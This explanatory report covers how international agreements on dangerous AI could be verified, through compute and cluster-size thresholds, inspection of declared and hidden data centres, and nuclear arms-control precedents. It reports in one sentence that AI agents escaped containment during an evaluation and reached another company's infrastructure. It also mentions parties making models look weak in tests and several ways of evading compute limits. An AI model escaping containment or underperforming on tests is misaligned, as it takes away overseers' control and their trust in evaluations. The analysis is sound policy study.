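# Verifying agreements on dangerous AI capabilities: detection, bargaining terms and hidden development

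## What an agreement on dangerous AI has to verify

An agreement on dangerous AI capabilities is a commitment by states or companies not to build certain AI systems, or not to build them beyond an agreed limit. The central problem is that each party is able to break its promise, so the others have to judge whether they would detect a breach while they could still respond. A state that expects to miss breaches by others has a reason not to sign, or to sign and keep building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state which holds back alone can fall behind its rivals and still face the hazard, because an uncontrolled system or an AI-assisted weapon from elsewhere would threaten it too.

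At the start of December 2026, no binding international agreement both limited frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and assigned anyone to check compliance. Governments and companies had made softer commitments. The US and China had agreed to set up a safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House had an accord with six companies that states no consequences for breach, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). There was also a "Paris call", which neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. In November the American and Chinese presidents also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. As US Treasury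 Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that understanding concerns the use of AI in war, not what either country may build.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In training, the developer's computers give the network some text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on trillions of words, the network can write, translate and program. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, which specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do far faster than ordinary processors.

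Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For a training run it is a product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds

An H100 chip is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. Five thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Five hundred would need almost two and a half years to reach the same total. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" for the work that thousands of high-end chips do over several months, and they estimate that leading developers had on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

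The chips sit in data centres, which have a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. During a large training run the chips must exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links to one another.

After this first stage, pre-training, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce these attempts, so from outside, reinforcement learning can look more like ordinary use than pre-training does. An inspector who has learned to recognise only pre-training may therefore miss it.

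In ordinary use, called inference, chips run the finished model on a user's request without changing its weights. Most chips that run models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods explains. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.) The presence of the chips therefore can't show whether an operator who claims to do only inference is telling the truth.

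These stages differ in how much evidence they leave. Chips come from a small number of factories, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced ones at about 90%. Data centres occupy land, draw power and give off heat, and their power use and internal network traffic can help to show what kind of work the chips are doing. Model weights fit on a few storage drives. Anyone with access can copy them, and nobody can recover them all once they have left the developer's control. An engineer can memorise the important training methods. The UN board, like most writers on the subject, therefore starts with compute, which is physical, countable and controlled by a few organisations.

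Compute is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that an agreement would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that the dangers of AI are too poorly understood for this to work. It therefore settles for checking that nobody is carrying out large training runs. Examining models directly is not yet a good alternative. The UN board judges that interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, is inadequate for proving a model's properties to another party, and MIRI's view in 2026 was that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A verifier could therefore confirm that every party had kept the rule and still not know whether the rule had prevented anything dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat that question as a separate, unsolved problem.

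### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

A United Nations background paper on security in outer space describes verification as an agreed process of collecting and assessing data to judge whether a state is meeting its treaty obligations. Monitoring is the collecting part. If inspectors fit a power meter in a data centre, reading the meter is monitoring. Verification also includes comparing the reading with the work the operator has reported and concluding, for example, that a fifth of the electricity is unexplained. Enforcement starts when somebody acts on that conclusion, for instance by imposing sanctions, stopping chip exports or shutting the site down.

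Nuclear agreements separate verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, judges compliance, and reports apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. It works with the consent of signatory states and cannot enforce anything on its own authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that any "IAEA for AI" would face the same constraint.

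Verification and enforcement overlap in two places. First, a party may refuse an inspection, which does not establish whether it has broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, or let the other parties presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Second, some proposed hardware would both verify compliance and block forbidden work. Whoever controls such a device could block work on another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use.

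How much states could verify depends on the rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build the equipment. It is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is more guarded. It says that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies concerned.

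### Declared and undeclared activity

Most verification schemes begin with declarations, in which a party tells the verifier about its chips, its data centres and the large jobs it runs on them. The verifier then has to determine whether the declared activity is what the party says it is, and whether the party has any undeclared activity.

Baker and colleagues split each question again, which gives a verifier four things to establish:

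- The party really did the training or inference that it reported. It might report a harmless model and train something else.
- The reported work keeps to the rule. A party might honestly list training data that include forbidden biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
- The known data centres did no other large jobs. A site can be on every list and still do secret work at night.
- No large collection of chips exists that the verifier does not know about, either in a hidden building or scattered over many small ones.

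If all four hold, no forbidden large-scale work has taken place. If a verifier can check only three of them well, a careful cheat will exploit the fourth. Baker and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances of detection. If the first three are each 90% and the chance of detecting hidden chips is 20%, the scheme offers about 20%, and further spending on the first three barely raises it. The rule assumes that the cheat knows where the checks are weakest and is able to exploit that weakness. It also doesn't cover small violations in several places at once. For that case, Baker and colleagues propose a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level that the whole agreement is meant to police.

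Declared and undeclared sites need different verification methods. At a declared site, the verifier can request access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put declared chip clusters under continuous on-site verification, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic and repeat runs of reported jobs. If inspectors still could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the hardware off. The verifier must first find an undeclared site, perhaps without any help from the state hiding it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods into those that need no cooperation from the suspected side, those that need the suspected state's cooperation, and those that need the chip makers' cooperation.

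Better checks at declared sites do not close the other gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that would sit beside AI chips and confirm how a developer had trained a model, but acknowledges that they cannot reveal anything about data centres without them, or about wholly secret ones. Research has nevertheless focused mostly on declared sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more attention to controlling monitored facilities than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They classified policies on paper and did not measure how well any of them would work, but the imbalance fits poorly with the rule of thumb above.

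Nuclear inspectors learned the same distinction from experience. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations, according to a chronology by the US Department of Energy (2021). Completeness is still harder to verify. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61 it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. Even a mature inspectorate with wide legal access and a measurable material therefore often cannot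 yet rule out hidden work, though this does not imply that any of the 61 states is hiding something.

The outcomes of early nuclear inspections depended heavily on the state's cooperation. The IAEA has contrasted South Africa, which helped inspectors successfully complete a long and difficult reconstruction of its nuclear past, with North Korea, which cooperated less as inconsistencies came to light. Inspectors could not determine whether North Korea's first declaration was complete.

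### Whom an agreement would bind, and to what

Leading states have the most to give up, because they could build a forbidden capability soonest. The United States and China currently lead, but not equally. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, though he was defending US export restrictions at the time. Lagging states would give up a chance to catch up, which may matter little to them now and a great deal later. Companies do most of the training, so a government's promise is only as reliable as its control over them. When a company breaks the rule, the other parties also have to work out whether its government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that failing to report one would count against them. States outside the agreement matter even if they have no ambitions of their own, because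 a developer can rent data-centre capacity there. The UN board lists this workaround among the weaknesses of checks based on tracking hardware.

The closest dangerous capability is advanced cyberattack, in which an AI system finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's networks with little expert direction. It has already appeared in some form. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

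An AI would be helping with biological weapons if its guidance let people make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Anthropic named biological weapons among the risks in its stock-market prospectus, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). A prospectus is a legal warning to investors, so this shows that the company takes the risk seriously, but it does not show how close AI is to having the capability.

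Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, looks partly within reach. BetaKit reports that recent systems have made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics within months. This is some evidence, but mathematics is only a related field, and a proof is easier to check than a research programme. Automated research also matters to a verifier because faster research could reduce the compute needed for the other capabilities, which would make the sites the verifier has to find smaller.

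Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, is the most distant of the four, and no developer has demonstrated it. Diplomats need to use the word carefully in their texts, because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence".

With current methods, the first superintelligence would probably come from a very large training run, which is what most verification proposals aim to detect. The other dangers could arise without one. Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. Someone who already has the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks needs only enough chips to run it, and an inspector looking for thousands of chips running for months would not detect that.

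## Choosing a limit whose breach can be observed

The most direct rule would ban building any model with a specific dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without expert help. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because a capability shows only when somebody tests or uses the model, and by then the developer has already trained it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats a capability limit as preferable but limits compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. For the same reason, a developer could break a capability rule by accident.

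Testing the finished model can also mislead, because a model that fails under the tester's conditions may succeed under others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the same weights can do more when a user gives the model many attempts, more time to reason, or scaffolding (software that supplies tools and memory and lets the model work in a loop). If a model finds a working attack in 2% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will almost certainly see it fail. Someone who runs 100 independent attempts and can tell which ones worked has about an 87% chance of finding a working attack.

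A party to an agreement also has a motive to make its model look weak in tests, or to submit a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats confirming that the right model was tested as a separate problem from the immaturity of the tests.

Outsiders may never get to test a model that a developer uses only internally. This matters most for automated AI research, because a company can benefit from that capability without selling access to anyone. Ansari reports that the EU AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but the practical duties for running such a model remain undeveloped.

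Companies set capability limits for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which require stronger security and deployment controls once a model crosses a capability threshold. A company can apply such a threshold because it has the model, can test it as often as it likes, and decides for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold, but a foreign government has none of these advantages.

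Regulators have used training compute instead. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. These rules depend on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking those figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

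### Five things an agreement could limit

Negotiators have used proxies before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It had no inspection provisions, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that intelligence services could judge what a shipyard was building from its guns, armour and engines. A good proxy must let outsiders notice when a party exceeds the limit, and a party that stays within the limit must be unlikely to reach the danger by another route. Proposals for AI use five proxies, and none meets both requirements well.

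Training compute leaves physical evidence and can be stated as a number, which helps in a dispute. Under the draft treaty, any unauthorised development over the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector who finds such a run need not also show that the model is dangerous. Training compute works best as a measure of danger for models trained from scratch. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model, or use more compute when running it. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in a design that relies heavily on inference.

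*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference compute as well as training compute toward the limit. This would track capability more closely but be much harder to verify. The paper cites a ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference, so a combined total would mostly count ordinary use, spread over a great many small requests.

Drafters also have to decide what counts as training. If a rule covers only pre-training, developers will move work into reinforcement learning. The draft treaty counts any process that optimises a model's weights as training. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded its main limit of 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so a treaty can't stop people from using these models, but it can forbid large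 further training runs to improve them.

Cluster size is the number of chips that work together, or their combined speed. A cluster exists before the forbidden run begins, so a limit on its size can give earlier warning than a limit on the run's total computation. A size limit also covers large-scale inference. But inspectors can't tell from the number of chips what they are used for, and a developer may be able to divide a job among several smaller clusters.

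Chip production has the fewest sites to monitor, but it is also the furthest removed from the danger. A cap on new chips doesn't cover those already sold, and the treaty's drafters argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world total. They use production controls mainly to support other limits. A factory may keep making AI chips only if inspectors can track them.

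A ban on certain research topics would address discoveries that let developers do more with less compute. Most of the evidence would come from people. The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and it relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to learn what they are working on. It also lists approved methods for medium-sized training runs, so that an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research. A small team with a new idea is still much harder to observe than a building full of chips. The parties would also have to agree on which research is permitted.

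Limits on deployment apply at the stage closest to the harm. A verifier can examine a public service, but not one that a government runs secretly for its own use. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production, yet he judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on a technology, they may do better to regulate behaviour. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for some cyberattacks, but it is a poor way to prevent a pandemic.

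An agreement therefore needs more than one of these limits. Limits on training compute and cluster size are the most practical ones to build it around, because both concern the same physical equipment and each covers part of what the other does not.

### Missiles, fermenters and data centres

Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe tried to explain this with two properties, which they assessed for 24 military technologies.

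The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. If distinguishability is low, a verifier has to see more. The second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If integration is high, an inspector with access will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement, a problem discussed in the next section.

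Breaches of a limit on missiles in silos are especially easy to observe, but long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. Better satellites surely helped, but Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets, because a 1971 US intelligence estimate cited the different boosters and launch sites as the way to tell the two apart.

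Biotechnology is the opposite extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets, according to an article in the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because of the technology and partly because negotiations broke down over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

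AI data centres fall somewhere between. War on the Rocks puts large training clusters there because they are big industrial installations that depend on a concentrated supply chain, but may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at the same time. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. They expect military systems to look just like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and predict that attempts at arms control will fail.

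These judgements differ partly because they concern different rules. Vaynman and Volpe discuss limits on military uses of AI. A compute limit applies to both civilian and military developers, so an inspector has to establish how much computing took place but can often ignore whom it was for, which is one of the hardest questions to answer.

A data centre is harder to check than a silo because an operator can switch its chips from permitted to forbidden work by loading another program. A very large site is still easy to see, so a rule about how many chips may be housed together resembles a rule about silos. A rule about what those chips may compute is more like a rule about what a fermenter may produce, and checking it requires access to the site or trustworthy records. Nuclear inspection, the model for many AI proposals, is only a partial precedent. Civilian and military nuclear plants are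 also hard to tell apart, but states could admit inspectors because nuclear technology has few other uses and a visit reveals little about the rest of their forces. A visit to a major data centre could reveal much more about a state's other activities.

Applying this theory to chips also calls for caution because Vaynman and Volpe studied complete weapons and weapon platforms, and left out components such as microprocessors. They expected most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and noted that no international agreement limited them, so an agreement on AI chips would lack a close precedent in their data. They add that states often had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the lack of agreements does not show that verification was the obstacle.

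### Thresholds in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: MIRI's draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table gives each proposal's figures, with processing speeds converted into numbers of H100 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

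| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
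| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. No experiment could settle which is right, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Given this uncertainty, MIRI's drafters chose a low threshold because they consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. They set it slightly below the training compute of strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), which also leaves a margin for improved methods.

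A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow models with up to about 300 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, but would require a licence for any run between 10^25 FLOP and the ban. An authority would have to decide whether each of these runs is safe enough to permit. To do so, it would need to make the judgements about capability that a compute limit is supposed to avoid. MIRI's lower ban leaves fewer such decisions, but it forbids many models that might have been harmless.

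A threshold can also trigger disclosure and monitoring instead of a ban or a licensing requirement. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a set size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Both could continue to develop AI, and each would have less reason to fear a surprise. This weaker bargain would be politically easier to reach, but the verifier would still have to look for large undeclared runs.

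The parties will soon come under pressure to change whatever threshold they choose. Better methods are a reason to lower it. But the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, which is a reason to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold at once if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing states approve it.

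### Why total compute and cluster size belong together

A limit on total compute and a limit on cluster size are connected by time. With H100s again running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, the time needed to reach a threshold is:

seconds = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

Ten thousand chips performing 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second and need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that total.

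| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Suppose an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP but doesn't limit cluster size. An operator with 1,000 unmonitored chips could break it in a month, perhaps before anyone investigated the site. If the agreement instead limited only unmonitored clusters, to 16 chips, nobody could do much in secret, but the operator of a large monitored cluster could train a model of any size without breaking a rule. With both limits in place, a party that wants to exceed the training limit has to use a monitored site or assemble a forbidden cluster, either of which a verifier could detect, or spend years training on 16 or fewer chips.

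The five-year figure depends on the assumptions. MIRI's drafters assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and arrive at two years for the same 16 chips. Their draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so switching to them doesn't let a developer perform more operations under the limit. Two years is still a long time to run a secret project on half a million dollars' worth of chips, but it leaves a much smaller margin than five.

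The margin is smaller for models that already exist. The draft treaty limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in about six months at 40% utilization, or about ten weeks on MIRI's faster assumptions. A developer could therefore break this limit with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The parties would have to either allow fewer unmonitored chips or accept that the limit on further training is hard to verify.

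Cluster limits also need a careful definition of a cluster. One hundred groups of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they could cooperate at full efficiency. The draft treaty therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or work together over any network. It also limits the chips' combined memory, which makes it harder to spread a large model over many small sites.

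The other proposals differ in how long a cluster just below the hardware threshold would take to reach the training threshold. If their processing-speed figures apply to a single training cluster, a developer just below the licensing level in *A Narrow Path* would have 100 H100s and need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the training itself requires a licence. Under *Keep the Future Human*, the developer would have 1,000 H100s and need less than ten months. The revoked US order set the reporting level for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 H100s. A cluster just under that level could reach the order's other threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in 29 days, and regulators would have had to rely on the developer to report the run.

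Lowering both limits would make the agreement harder to enforce. If improved methods forced the parties to cut the total from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, they would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to one or two to preserve the five-year wait. The agreement would then cover many more owners, and MIRI's drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips, and partly because lower limits are increasingly hard to enforce.

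### Leaving out what nobody can check

Negotiators do not have to cover every activity that worries them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site. Each visit would also have given the inspecting country an opportunity to spy. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

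The three and the seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they did not resolve these differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. In 1974 they agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT.

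The 1925 Geneva Protocol took a similar approach. Chemical and biological weapons were hard to tell apart from the products of ordinary industry, so the protocol banned only their use in war, which other countries could observe more easily than production or storage.

The equivalent for AI would be to ban large training runs but exempt small clusters and the ordinary use of existing models. MIRI's draft treaty, though strict, already does much of this. The exemptions lose little if the parties mainly fear superintelligence from a very large run, but they may leave out most of the threat if the parties fear AI-assisted cyberattacks. The treaty of 1963 had a similar gap, since it left both countries free to go on developing warheads underground.

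## Working out how much detection is needed and how much access is safe

How much checking an agreement needs, whether on nuclear tests or on AI, depends on what a cheater would gain, how fast it could succeed, and what it would lose if caught. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put these quantities into one inequality. They added a second inequality because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack.

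### Making compliance worth more than cheating

In the model, one state, the builder, could secretly acquire a new capability, and another, the monitor, watches for it. In each of a series of short periods, the two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. The monitor either proposes a split or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the builder accepts the split, it decides whether to spend money on arming.

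Without a deal the builder arms, because the monitor has to offer more to a stronger rival. The monitor then puts up with this or responds, and either way the two sides waste resources. Under a deal, the builder promises not to arm and gets a better split in return. If the monitor catches it arming, the deal ends. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is patience. A benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit now.
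- λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects a period of secret work that has not succeeded.
- S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the largest reward the monitor can offer before it would do better without the deal.
- k is what one period of arming costs the builder.
- W is the builder's payoff once it is armed.
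- V is the builder's payoff if the monitor catches and punishes it.

S, W and V count all future periods, not just the next one.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from being armed instead of punished, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheat should expect to lose. A cheat loses the reward if it succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the new capability, and also if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt.

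The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real dispute. With δ = 0.95, a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. An arms race would leave the monitor with 10 and the builder with V = 6, and would waste the remaining S = 4. An armed builder could secure W = 14. A period of secret work lowers the builder's payoff by k = 0.1 and has a 15% chance of success (λ = 0.15).

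Temptation: −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.15 × (14 − 6) = 1.04

Expected loss: 0.95 × (0.15 + 0.85τ) × 4 = 0.57 + 3.23τ

The expected loss equals the temptation when τ is about 0.15, so the monitor needs about a 15% chance of detection per period. If the builder works twice as fast (λ = 0.30), the temptation rises to 2.18, the expected loss becomes 1.14 + 2.66τ, and the required chance of detection rises to about 39%.

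Faster development requires closer monitoring because it raises the expected prize by more than it raises the loss that comes with success, and because it gives the monitor fewer chances to catch an unfinished project. A builder with λ = 0.15 needs almost seven periods on average to finish, while one with λ = 0.30 needs just over three.

A 15% chance of detection is enough to deter the slower builder, but a slower builder that cheated anyway would succeed before getting caught about 55% of the time. The 15% is therefore a minimum, and it assumes a builder that weighs the odds as the monitor expects. If one success could cause a catastrophe, the designer of an agreement should want a much higher chance of detection.

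The amount of detection needed depends on the size of the advantage gained by cheating as well as the speed. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred weapons than under a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter less when everyone already has many. The same reasoning may count against very low compute thresholds. A secret training run far above the limit could bring a larger advantage if all parties had stopped at modest models than if they already had strong ones.

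### Access the monitor would rather not exploit

Satellites, spies and intercepted messages may provide the required τ without the builder's help. If they fall short, the builder can raise τ by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or handing over records. Coe and Vaynman show that if this access revealed only whether the builder was arming, some imperfect level of it would always make a deal possible. This would be true even if cheating were very tempting, so fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit arms.

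Real access does reveal other things. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout, and the monitor might then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Call the monitor's payoff from exploiting its access E. The second condition is

1 + δE − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The condition compares the combined value of the two states' alternatives to the deal with the total value they have to divide. The monitor can exploit what it has learned, and the builder can shut the inspectors out and arm openly. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which has already begun.) If the alternatives are together worth more than the total, no division of it can persuade both states to stay in the deal.

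In the illustrative case, E may rise to about 12.9 when λ = 0.15, but only to 11.7 when λ = 0.30. Faster development therefore makes both conditions harder to meet. The monitor needs more access, while the builder can safely grant less because its alternative to the deal has improved.

The table shows what remains between the two limits if the monitor detects nothing without access and if access gives it an advantage, at the builder's expense, that grows in proportion to τ. With perfect detection, this advantage would be worth either 2 or 4.

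| Military value of perfect access | Workable detection chance, λ = 0.15 | Workable detection chance, λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% to 100% | 50% to 85% |
| 4 | 18% to 73% | None: at least 68% needed, at most 43% safe |

In the bottom right-hand case, both states would gain from a deal, but none is possible because any access that satisfies the monitor also gives it too good a reason to attack. This is true even if both states are rational and honest.

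How much an inspection reveals depends on what the agreement limits and where the limited activity takes place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapon-making is a smaller job that many military bases could do and disguise as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit those bases and would see far more. Inspections also reveal less at a civilian firm in a country with a free press than at an army plant in a country that hides its economic troubles and the divisions within its government.

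### Iraq and the interwar navies

Coe and Vaynman tested these ideas on arms rivalries that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between 1991 and 2003, the obvious bargain was for Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and prove it, and for the United States to drop its sanctions and threats. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

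A deal with Iraq needed very intrusive inspections. Iraq had a lot to gain from cheating and still had the experts to do it, and the United States could not rely on its intelligence agencies to notice. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and inspectors learned of important parts of its weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

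Those inspections threatened Saddam personally. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors happened at sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

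This is good evidence that Saddam's government saw the danger and acted on it. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without that danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war, which is much harder to establish. They cite the postwar search as proof that inspectors could have settled the question, but that search took place in an occupied country. The case is a warning to anyone drafting an AI agreement about treating refusal as a breach, since a government may refuse access to a data centre to protect something else in the building.

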